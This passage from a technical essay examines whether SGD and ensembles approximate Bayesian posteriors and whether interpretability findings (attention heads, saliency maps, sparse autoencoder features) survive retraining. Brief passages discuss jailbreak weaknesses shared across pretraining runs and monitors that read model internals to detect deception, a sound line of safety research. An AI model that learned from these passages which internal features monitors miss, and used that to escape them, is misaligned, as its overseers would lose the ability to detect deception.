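In the one-weight model c x, every training run ends at the single best slope, so all members of the ensemble have the same slope, even though the posterior over the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 100 examples. An ensemble can represent several regions, but it puts only one point where each run ends and leaves out the spread around it.

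The posterior and an ensemble also weight the regions differently. If the free energies of two regions differ by 5, the posterior gives the region with lower free energy about 148 times as much weight. In an ensemble, the proportions depend on how often training reaches each region.

But an ensemble and a posterior can coincide. In the earlier two-input model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the training data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂ = 1. With a Gaussian prior of unit variance on each weight and plenty of data, the posterior's outputs on the input (1, 0) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Plain SGD preserves the initial difference w₁ − w₂, so if we draw the initial weights from the prior, the ensemble's outputs on this input have the same distribution as the posterior's. If we draw them with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the ensemble's spread falls to 0.07. If we add weight decay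 and train for long enough, the spread disappears. How closely an ensemble resembles a posterior therefore depends on training details, such as the scale of the initial weights, that are not part of Bayes' rule.

The best argument for the Bayesian interpretation is empirical. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles agreed with HMC about as often as SGLD did and more often than variational inference, even though SGLD and variational inference are both considered Bayesian methods. They slightly overstate their results when they write that ensembles also beat SGLD on a measure of distance between predicted probabilities, since their own figures are 0.115 for ensembles and 0.110 for SGLD, where lower is better. On corrupted images, the ensemble's agreement with HMC falls to 79%.

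D'Angelo and Fortuin showed that ensembles can converge to true posterior samples if one adds a force that pushes the members apart. This supports the connection between ensembles and posteriors, but it also suggests that an ordinary ensemble lacks something needed to sample from the posterior. An ensemble seems best described as a different object whose average prediction is often close to the posterior's on familiar inputs. That may be enough for someone who only wants good predictions, but the number of ensemble members that reached a certain solution does not give its posterior probability.

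### Cold posteriors

If the posterior were the right distribution to average over, sharpening it should make predictions worse. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They sampled from

p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

where U is the same landscape as in HMC and T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/10, the distribution behaves as if the dataset contained ten copies of every example and the Gaussian prior had a tenth of the variance. As T approaches zero, all the probability collapses onto the MAP estimates.

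On CIFAR-10, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 gave about 88% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained by SGD. The average improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10 and still beat the single network at T = 1/10,000. For a text classifier trained on IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had used such "cold" posteriors, two of them unintentionally.

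They then looked for a mistake in the sampling. Bayesian theory guarantees that T = 1 is best on average when the data are drawn from the model and prior. On small networks with such artificial data, the results from both their sampler and HMC matched this. On the real data, the effect remained when they changed the batch size and when they extrapolated to an infinite number of samples. To check whether sampling destroyed some useful bias from SGD's starting point, they trained a network with SGD, switched to sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy. This made a sampling error unlikely, so they turned to the likelihood and the prior.

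Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. The augmentation randomly flips each image and shifts it by up to four pixels in each direction, producing up to 162 versions. These versions carry more information than a single image, but much less than 162 independent ones. A likelihood that counts them as one example gives the data too little influence, and lowering the temperature partly corrects this.

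Data augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues also saw the effect in their text classifier, which used none. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on the same reviews with HMC and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy. The two experiments used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in the first and 1/40 in the second), so the prior may account for the disagreement.

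Careful data selection is another possible cause. If the makers of a dataset keep only images that are easy to label, the labels contain less noise than the model assumes, so each one should have more influence. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that selection, augmentation and the prior can each produce the cold-posterior effect alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, proves more generally that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. This helps reconcile the other explanations, since a likelihood that undercounts the data and a prior that is too strong can both cause underfitting. The proof doesn't identify which of them is at work in a given network.

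Bayesian inference gives the best average predictions only if the prior and likelihood are right, so the cold-posterior effect does not refute it. But the effect does mean that "the posterior" of a neural network is less well defined than it looks from the formula, because tuning the temperature T for the best test accuracy changes the distribution over the weights.

### Priors chosen for convenience

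A critic can object that a posterior is only as meaningful as its prior, and that nobody believes the weights of an image classifier are independent Gaussians. The usual reply, that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior, fails along flat directions, where the likelihood is constant and the prior alone determines the distribution. In the a b x model, for example, the prior gives (1, 1) a higher density than (2, 0.5), and adding examples never changes the ratio between them.

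Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for the image classifier from their prior, a standard Gaussian, and ran the untrained network on the CIFAR-10 images. Each random network gave most of its probability to the same few classes, whatever the image showed, so the prior was a poor match for what people would reasonably expect of an image classifier. Changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the cold-posterior effect.

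Izmailov and colleagues were less worried about the choice of prior. Accuracy on IMDB was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more large weights. They argue that the distribution over functions is what matters, and that the architecture shapes it much more than the prior over weights does. They also found that averaging very confident networks does not necessarily produce overconfident predictions. On some images, the networks in an HMC chain alternated between giving the right answer a probability near 1 and near 0, so their average prediction was appropriately uncertain.

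The prior made a much larger difference in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025). They used SGLD to sample the weights of a three-layer network that classifies MNIST digits. Accuracy was 95.2% with a Gaussian prior and 98.0% with a "horseshoe" prior, which expects most weights to be tiny and a few to be large. Their improved sampler, by comparison, changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Their network was fully connected, with no built-in knowledge of images, which may be why the prior mattered more than in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

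A defender of Bayesian methods can fairly reply that ordinary training also depends on choices made for convenience, such as the initial weights and the strength of weight decay. A prior at least makes the assumptions explicit. But the resulting probabilities still don't mean much unless the prior is good.

### Recent methods and language models

Exact sampling is still confined to small problems. Arnstad and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that such samplers "remain too costly to be practical" for larger networks, and the largest test of their own method used MNIST. The method moves each weight at constant speed and reverses its direction at random times, set so that the path spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. When a weight reaches zero, it stays there for a random period, so the samples include networks in which many weights are exactly zero. These networks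 can be more robust to noisy inputs than ordinary Bayesian neural networks.

Millard and colleagues instead start from trained networks and sample other networks nearby. They report better results than SGD and deep ensembles on several image tasks. However, when they weight their samples, they give the whole dataset only as much influence as a single example. They call this a cold posterior, although it flattens the distribution, whereas Wenzel and colleagues sharpened it. They acknowledge that the method no longer targets the true posterior. Their results are evidence for averaging over nearby networks, but not for strict Bayesian inference.

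Sampling the full posterior is infeasible for large language models. Pretraining makes roughly one pass over the data, so 61 million passes would take as much compute as 61 million pretraining runs. Even if this were possible, the samples might have little in common with the models people use. If we treat each of Nemotron 3 Super's 25 trillion training tokens as one example, then by the free-energy formula, an LLC lower by a million would compensate for a loss only about 0.0000012 higher. The posterior would therefore concentrate on weights with extremely low loss, whereas pretraining stops while the loss is still falling.

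More modest methods are feasible. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers that explore the region around a known solution in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also cite work that applies such samplers to language models of that size, mainly for interpretability. One can also treat only some of the weights as uncertain. Fine-tuning often trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the pretrained weights fixed. One can then fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter alone, or train several adapters and average their predictions.

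An average of this kind covers uncertainty about the fine-tuning but not about the pretraining. In the jailbreak experiments described earlier, models that shared a pretraining run had more similar weaknesses than models with different pretraining seeds. A collection of adapters on one pretrained model would probably miss most of that variation, so its predictions could look much more certain than those from a collection of separately pretrained models.

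## When SGD behaves like a sampler from the posterior

The claim that SGD samples from the posterior can mean that a single long run moves through weight space and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It can also mean that if we train many networks from random starting weights, their final weights are distributed according to the posterior.

A single run can sample the posterior over time even when the end points of many runs don't match it, and the reverse can also happen. In the one-weight model c x with noisy labels, a run with a constant learning rate keeps moving around the best slope, and with the right learning rate its spread matches the posterior's. But if every run lowers its learning rate at the end, they all end at the same slope. In the earlier two-input model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the end points of many runs can match the posterior, but no single run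 explores it because plain SGD never changes w₁ − w₂.

### One long run, in one dimension

Mandt and colleagues worked out when the first claim holds. Their argument is easiest to follow with a single weight w. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is h w²/2, so that h is the curvature and the best weight is zero. The gradient on one example is h w plus noise of variance s², and averaging over a batch of S examples reduces that variance to s²/S. One SGD step with learning rate e then gives

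w(t+1) = (1 − e h) w(t) − e z(t)

where z(t) is the batch noise. The first term pulls w towards zero and the second pushes it around. If w has variance V before the step, it has variance (1 − e h)² V + e² s²/S afterwards. In the stationary distribution a step leaves the variance unchanged, so we can set the two equal and solve:

V = e s² / (S h (2 − e h)) ≈ e s² / (2 h S)

The approximation is good when e h is small. With n examples and a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−n h w²/2), which is a Gaussian of variance 1/(n h). The two variances match when

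e = 2S / (n s²)

With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and s² = 1, SGD's distribution matches the posterior at a learning rate of 0.02. This rate doesn't depend on the curvature, because a steeper valley narrows both distributions by the same factor.

Other learning rates give a Gaussian of the wrong width. The ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's is e n s²/(2S), which acts as the temperature T from the previous section. In the example, a learning rate of 0.2 gives the posterior at a temperature of 10, and 0.002 gives it at 0.1. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training lowers this temperature, so the saved weights lie closer to the MAP estimate than a typical posterior sample would.

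Successive weights are similar, so a run needs many steps to produce an independent sample. If h = 1 in the example, it needs about 100 steps, or one pass through the data. Mandt and colleagues argue that no sampler based on batch gradients can produce more than one useful sample per pass. A language model's training run that uses most of its data only once would therefore yield about one sample, even if it met all the assumptions of the calculation.

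### Where networks break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian and equally strong at every point the run reaches, that the steps are small, and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. These assumptions can be reasonable for simple models. When Mandt and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data on wine quality, the spread of the weights closely matched what their formula predicted.

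With more than one weight, the match is usually inexact even if the assumptions hold. The best single learning rate depends on the average gradient variance across directions, so SGD can spread too widely in one direction and too little in another. If the model describes the data correctly, the gradient variance in each direction equals the curvature there, and SGD spreads equally in all directions, while the posterior is wider where the curvature is lower. For 10,000 examples and two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the posterior's standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.1, while SGD's are both 0.014, only a seventh of the posterior's in the flatter direction.

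Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance makes the match exact. Here that makes the steps in the flatter direction 100 times as large. Adam and similar optimizers rescale by the inverse square root instead, which would make those steps only about 10 times as large. The exact correction also requires a table with d² entries for d weights, which is impractical for a large network.

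The a b x model breaks the assumptions more seriously. Its loss is flat along the hyperbola ab = 1, so it doesn't rise quadratically in every direction. The noise isn't constant either, because the noise in each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Along the hyperbola, the curvature and the noise are both zero, so the formula for V becomes 0/0. The posterior still has a definite spread in that direction, which comes from the prior.

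### Adding noise: SGLD

Welling and Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in 2011 to turn SGD into a proper sampler. Its update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − (e/2) n g(t) + √e z(t)

Here g(t) is the gradient of the average loss on a batch, including a small term for the prior, and z(t) is now fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 for each weight. Multiplying by n turns the average loss into the total loss that appears in the posterior. The added noise is equally strong in every direction, so the weights can also move along flat directions.

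The batch noise remains and makes the distribution too wide. In the one-weight example, each step adds a variance of e from the deliberate noise and e² n² s²/(4S) from the batch. The stationary variance exceeds the posterior's by a fraction of about e n² s²/(4S), which vanishes as e approaches zero, and this is the basis of SGLD's guarantee. But smaller steps also explore more slowly, and Mandt and colleagues point out that exploration becomes infinitely slow in the limit where the sampling becomes exact.

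Even modest accuracy requires many passes through the data. With the same 10,000 examples and batches of 100, keeping the excess variance to 1% requires e = 4 × 10⁻⁸. If h = 1, each independent sample then takes about 10,000 steps, or 100 passes. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, each takes about 10,000 passes.

Moving between separate regions is even harder because the expected time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between them. In the a b x model with 100 examples, going from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) means crossing the origin, where n times the loss is 50, so the expected time contains a factor on the order of 10²¹. Spare units can remove such barriers in a larger network. But we can rarely show that a run was long enough to visit every important region, so the quality of SGLD's approximation is unknown in practice.

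Theorists also like SGLD because they know which distribution it converges to. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) use a version with full-batch gradients, so the only noise is what they add deliberately. They can then study the final state of training through its posterior and ignore the path that led there. Whether the results carry over to ordinary SGD is a separate question.

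### Many runs: comparing functions

The randomness in the second claim can come from the initial weights, so a run doesn't have to explore anything. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this claim by comparing functions instead of weight vectors. They turned each dataset into a two-way choice, such as whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and trained networks until they classified every training example correctly. They defined a network's function as its list of answers on a fixed test set, usually of 100 images, so two networks with the same answers count as the same function even if their weights differ. With 100 images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists.

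Mingard and colleagues estimated how often training reaches each function by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each list of answers on the test images appeared. The posterior probability of a function is the chance that random weights produce it, given that they fit the training set. Guessing weights until they fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process. When the layers of a random network are very wide, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances one can calculate from the architecture. Conditioning this Gaussian on the training labels gives a distribution over the outputs on the test images. Each sample from that distribution gives one function, with positive outputs read as one class and negative outputs as the other. This method needs a further approximation for cross-entropy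 but not for squared error.

The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 MNIST images, with a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. Individual probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

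Mingard and colleagues also found good, though sometimes looser, correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar results on MNIST. They conclude that the posterior largely determines which function training finds, and the choice of optimiser has only a second-order effect.

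The test is less demanding than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, as Jordan later did for CIFAR-10. The probability of a function is therefore roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. If two methods have about the same chance of error on each image, they will also roughly agree on the probability of every function. This agreement is still informative, but it only requires matching 100 error probabilities, most of them presumably close to zero. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment can't show whether training and the posterior agree on unfamiliar inputs, where solutions differ most.

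### Where the match fails

The match became much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training found the functions that the posterior favours, but about three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian-process sample.

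Their explanation relies on the volume hypothesis. If some functions have vastly more volume than others, an optimiser's bias is too weak to change the ranking. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the optimiser's bias can have more effect. The correlation also became significantly tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, which fits this explanation. The effect of dataset size may also help explain why Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 images, found such a large gap between SGD and random guessing.

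A second-order effect can still matter in practice. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior depends on neither setting, so it can't explain these differences.

Methods with similar average error can also differ in the functions they find. The neural tangent kernel, the infinite-width theory of gradient descent with tiny steps, gives a different distribution over functions from the Bayesian one. The kernel's average error in the main experiment was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, but the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

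The Gaussian process is a questionable stand-in for the posterior of a real network. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden units keep the distribution of weights they had before training, so they never adapt to the task, as explained by Göring and colleagues. They used SGLD to train networks with 512 hidden units on a task whose answer depends on only a few of the inputs. Above a critical number of training examples, the networks abruptly aligned with the target function and their error fell rapidly, whereas the Gaussian-process theory predicts only a smooth improvement. Mingard and colleagues chose wide networks to stay near the limit, and classifying digits may not require much adaptation. On tasks that do require it, SGD could match the Gaussian process without matching the finite network's posterior.

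### Similar functions, different weights

SGD's distribution over weights can differ completely from the posterior even where their distributions over functions match. With noisy labels, SGD in the a b x model drifts along the hyperbola until a² = b². The points satisfying this condition form two diagonal lines, which have no area, so they have probability zero under the posterior but probability one under SGD in the long run. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite in both directions. They think using SGD to approximate a posterior is likely to fail in any model with this kind of symmetry.

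SGD and the posterior can agree closely on functions even when the divergence between their distributions over weights is infinite. Ziyin and colleagues also derive the stationary distribution of the product ab, which is the slope of the model's line. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and each label is x plus noise of variance 1. When e/S is small, their formula gives slopes that are nearly Gaussian, with a variance of about e/S and a peak at about 1 − 1.5e/S. If e/S = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the peak is at 0.985. The posterior for 100 examples has nearly the same distribution of slopes, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 and an average of 0.99, even though its distribution over weights doesn't overlap with SGD's.

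The results of Mingard and colleagues and of Ziyin and colleagues are therefore consistent, because the first concern functions and the second concern weights. The comparison of functions is relevant to predictions. Working out which weights or internal mechanisms a run is likely to produce requires the comparison of weights, where the symmetry matters.

At high learning rates the functions differ too. Ziyin and colleagues show that above a threshold value of e/S, which depends on the data, both weights shrink to zero and the model learns nothing. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so near the origin both the average gradient and its noise shrink, and SGD gets stuck. The posterior gives this region almost no probability, since with 100 examples the likelihood at the origin is lower than at a good solution by a factor of about e⁵⁰. SGLD would not get stuck this way,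 because its added noise doesn't shrink. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate.

When the learning rate is small, SGD can take a long time to approach its stationary distribution. In the earlier example with noisy labels and one example per batch, 100,000 steps shrink the gap between a² and b² by a factor of about 22,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, but by only 10% at a learning rate of 0.001. Ziyin and colleagues state formally that the limits of zero noise and infinite time can't be exchanged. The gap never closes if the noise goes to zero first, but it always closes if time goes to infinity first. A theorem about the stationary distribution may therefore describe a real run badly, even when the theorem is correct and the learning rate is small.

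### A posterior limited by what SGD can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe SGD without assuming quadratic minima. They compare late training to a fluid spreading through porous rock, where narrow channels and dead ends slow it down. In an ordinary random walk, distance grows as the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. When they continued to train a language model with about a million weights, the distance its weights moved grew roughly as the cube root of time, so going twice as far took about eight times as long. In three image networks, the weights barely moved any further.

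Their theory relates this slowness to two numbers. One is the local learning coefficient λ. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, which says how quickly the run spreads into the low-loss volume around it. If SGD settles into a steady state within a region where λ is constant, its distribution there is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where L is the empirical loss and ξ is the length scale at which one measures the movement. The likelihood is exp(−n L(w)), so this is a tempered version of it, with D in place of 1/n. Because D depends on λ and d_s, the effective temperature differs between regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is to SGD.

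To test the idea, they trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method's solutions fell in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for the tempering, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

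This is weaker support than it looks, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ = 0.5 by checking which value made the predicted distribution fit the SGD runs. If d_s stays the same, the formula implies that regions with a higher λ are hotter when ξ is below 1 and colder when it is above 1, so fitting ξ also set the direction of the effect. They also calculate d_s from the measured distances and λ, so their other experiments confirm that the weights move slowly but don't independently test the explanation.

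The theory also conflicts with the law of balance. It treats the noise as equally strong in all directions, whereas SGD's noise in the a b x model has no component along the hyperbola. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that the error from this assumption becomes small at low learning rates or large batch sizes, but only because the noise itself becomes small. The error doesn't shrink relative to the noise. They also acknowledge that a steady state may not exist, because label noise could keep the weights circulating, and that the theory doesn't properly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

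### Does Bayesian theory describe training?

Singular learning theory predicts which regions of weight space the posterior concentrates in. Critics object that networks are trained by SGD rather than sampled from the posterior, and Murfet acknowledges this gap. In the earlier free-energy example, adding data suddenly shifts the posterior from a simple region to a more accurate one. This can happen because the posterior is recalculated for each dataset. An SGD run that has settled in the simple region would have to move through weight space to the more accurate one, and it might never get there.

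Defenders can reply that Bayesian predictions are often right anyway. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small attention layer learns to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that lets language models continue repeated sequences. Lavie and colleagues derived a posterior over attention patterns and used it to predict how much data the layer needs. For standard attention, they predicted a sudden switch from attending to all tokens equally to attending to the previous one. Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled with SGLD both made the switch at about 300 training sequences, as predicted.

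The result is impressive, but it tests only the peak of the posterior. With a simplified form of attention, some Adam runs stopped in local minima, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the global minimum. SGLD would need no such selection if it ran for long enough, because it would visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. So the posterior correctly predicted where successful runs ended but not how often runs succeeded. With standard attention, every run reached the global minimum.

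Another reply does not depend on a steady state. Mingard and colleagues warn that analogies with statistical physics may hold only on prohibitively long timescales, and most of their runs stopped as soon as the training error reached zero. They suggest a comparison with evolution instead. Evolution tends to first find the RNA shapes that random sequences fold into most often, well before it could have explored all the possibilities. SGD might likewise reach high-volume functions first because there are more ways to run into them. This would explain why end points resemble the posterior even though no single run samples from it, but Mingard and colleagues say the analogy needs further work.

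A researcher can estimate the local learning coefficient of a network trained with AdamW without claiming that AdamW samples from a posterior, because the coefficient depends on the loss surface around a weight vector and not on how training reached it. But the estimate doesn't give the probability that another run would end in the same region. Estimating that probability would require a theory of the optimiser or many more runs.

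## What interpretability methods find when a model is trained again

A researcher might report that a certain attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, stops a language model from repeating a name. The claim could be about that one model, or it could be that models with this architecture develop such a head when trained on this kind of text. The researcher can test the first claim without any other training runs, by switching the head off and checking whether the model starts repeating names. Testing the second claim requires many runs, because a single run shows only one of the possible outcomes.

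Safety auditors have reasons to make both claims. An audit of a deployed model concerns one set of weights, and a mechanism for deceiving users would be just as dangerous if it arose only because of the random seed. But developers also train new versions, and they need to know whether a monitor that reads one version's internals will work on the next. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) adds a scientific reason to compare runs, which is that a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease is poor evidence about the disease unless it also appears in runs with other seeds.

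The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits, so findings about one network would carry over to another. This is hard to test because findings can change for reasons other than retraining. Some interpretability tools have random initial weights of their own, so applying one twice to the same network can give different results. An analyst's choice of prompts and settings can also change the result.

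An interpretability tool that gives unstable results undermines claims about a single model, because when two reasonable analyses of the same weights contradict each other, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Differences between training runs do not undermine these claims, since a researcher can correctly describe two networks that work differently.

### Attention heads in retrained language models

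Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models to measure how much attention heads vary between runs. The smaller models had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of them had only attention layers, and the rest also had the usual layers of ordinary units (MLP layers) in between. The team trained each design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which made 24 configurations, and ran each configuration 50 times. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, five times with each optimiser.

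The symmetries described earlier make it pointless to compare the weights directly, so Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns. On a prompt of T tokens, a head's pattern is a T × T table of how much attention each token pays to itself and to each earlier token. The rows and columns stand for tokens, so tables from different networks line up without any adjustment. The stability score of a head takes three steps to calculate:

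- On each of 100 prompts, compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of every head in the same layer of another run.
- Average over the prompts and keep the similarity of the best match.
- Average this number over all the other runs.

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in that layer with the same pattern. In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so similar heads in other layers account for little of the dip.

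The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because they can depend on prompt length. For example, in a prompt of T tokens, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the first token have a similarity of 1/T, because their patterns overlap only where the first token attends to itself. Their similarity is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. This may partly explain the paper's finding that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer.

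Stability scores also depend on how varied the heads within a layer are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers tend to resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will have a good match in another run, so some of the early layers' stability probably just reflects a lack of variety. But variety alone doesn't explain the lower scores in the middle layers, since a distinctive head that recurred in every run would still score 1.

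AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but it barely changed perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Models trained with different recipes can therefore predict text about equally well and still differ in how reproducible their internals are. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights were less stable. In the 8-layer configurations, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. Query weight size can't be the whole cause, though, because the query–key symmetry described earlier lets it change without affecting the attention pattern.

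They also found that the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to, was consistently more stable than the heads. This suggests that different sets of heads can add up to much the same result. However, they measured the residual stream differently, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two networks by which inputs each represents as similar, and it ignores any rotation of the activations, which could explain part of the difference in stability.

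Their most worrying claim for interpretability is that the unstable heads in later layers matter more to the model's performance than stable heads in the same layer. To test this, they switched off one head at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, the correlation between a head's instability and that rise was small and noisy, and was computed from at most 16 heads, so this part of the evidence is weak.

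Individual neurons seem to recur even less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. The neurons that recurred tended to have clear interpretations, so a researcher who picks out the neurons that are easiest to explain may overestimate how much networks have in common.

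### Opposite explanations of the same output

Retraining can also reverse what a method appears to show. In the a b x model, the hidden unit's activation is b x. The networks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, and the initial weights determine which of the two a trained network resembles. A researcher who reads the activation as if it were the output would see the correct answer, x, in the first network and −x in the second.

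Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found something similar in vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, and many of them classify the image from one extra token. To map where such a network detects an object, researchers often apply its final classification step to each patch separately. Schaffer and colleagues call the map aligned if patches on the object score higher on average than the background, and inverted if they score lower. Of 25 image classifiers, 19 were aligned on at least two-thirds of the images and four were inverted on more than two-thirds. Those four still classified images accurately. Every model they tested that had learned to match images with captions was inverted.

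They then trained small caption-matching models on artificial images, using three seeds for each of 81 settings. In some settings, the seed changed the kind of map. In at least one setting, the three seeds gave an aligned model, an inverted model and a model whose maps showed no clear relation to the object. Models with the same settings performed about equally well.

A theorem in the same work shows why the loss does not rule this out. For a single-layer toy transformer, Schaffer and colleagues construct weights that compute the best possible classifier and give exactly the same outputs for every permitted value of α, a number in the attention layer. The map is aligned on average when α is positive and inverted when α is −1 or less, and it approaches zero as α grows large in either direction.

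The experiments with seeds used very small models, and nobody retrained the large ones. Among the large models, the training objective predicted the kind of map fairly well, so the seed may matter less there. A researcher who wants to explain a particular vision transformer can avoid the problem by checking the method on images where the object's location is known, but a method validated on one network may not work on another.

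### Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites another model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder computes a strength for each of many features, and the common TopK version sets all but the k largest strengths to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original activation. Many researchers hope that the directions correspond to the concepts the model uses.

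An SAE is itself a neural network, and its training also ends at one of many possible weight vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how much this matters by changing only the SAE's initial weights and keeping the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed. The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder and once on the decoder, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

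By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Evidently some features recur reliably and many others hardly ever do. The share of features unique to one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

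Features found in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but some that didn't recur were still quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the feature. The closest available match in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it.

This matters because some researchers have hoped to use SAEs to list all of a model's features and so verify that, for example, it will never lie. If one SAE contains no feature for deception, an SAE trained with another seed might still contain one. Finding a feature is much better evidence than failing to find one, because researchers can test a found feature directly by changing it and watching what the model does.

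The matching rule may exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose that one SAE uses three perpendicular directions, and that a second SAE uses three others, which in terms of the first set are

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These are also perpendicular to each other, and the two sets span the same three-dimensional space. Yet no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the features would count as shared. Only the space as a whole would be reproducible, which would help a researcher who wants to monitor or remove all of it, but not one who interprets the features one at a time.

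How much the seed matters also depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds when SAEs had fewer features or trained longer. SAEs of an older design, with ReLU units and a penalty on the total strength of the features, were also more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this design, trained on GPT-2, had found over 90% of features shared between seeds.

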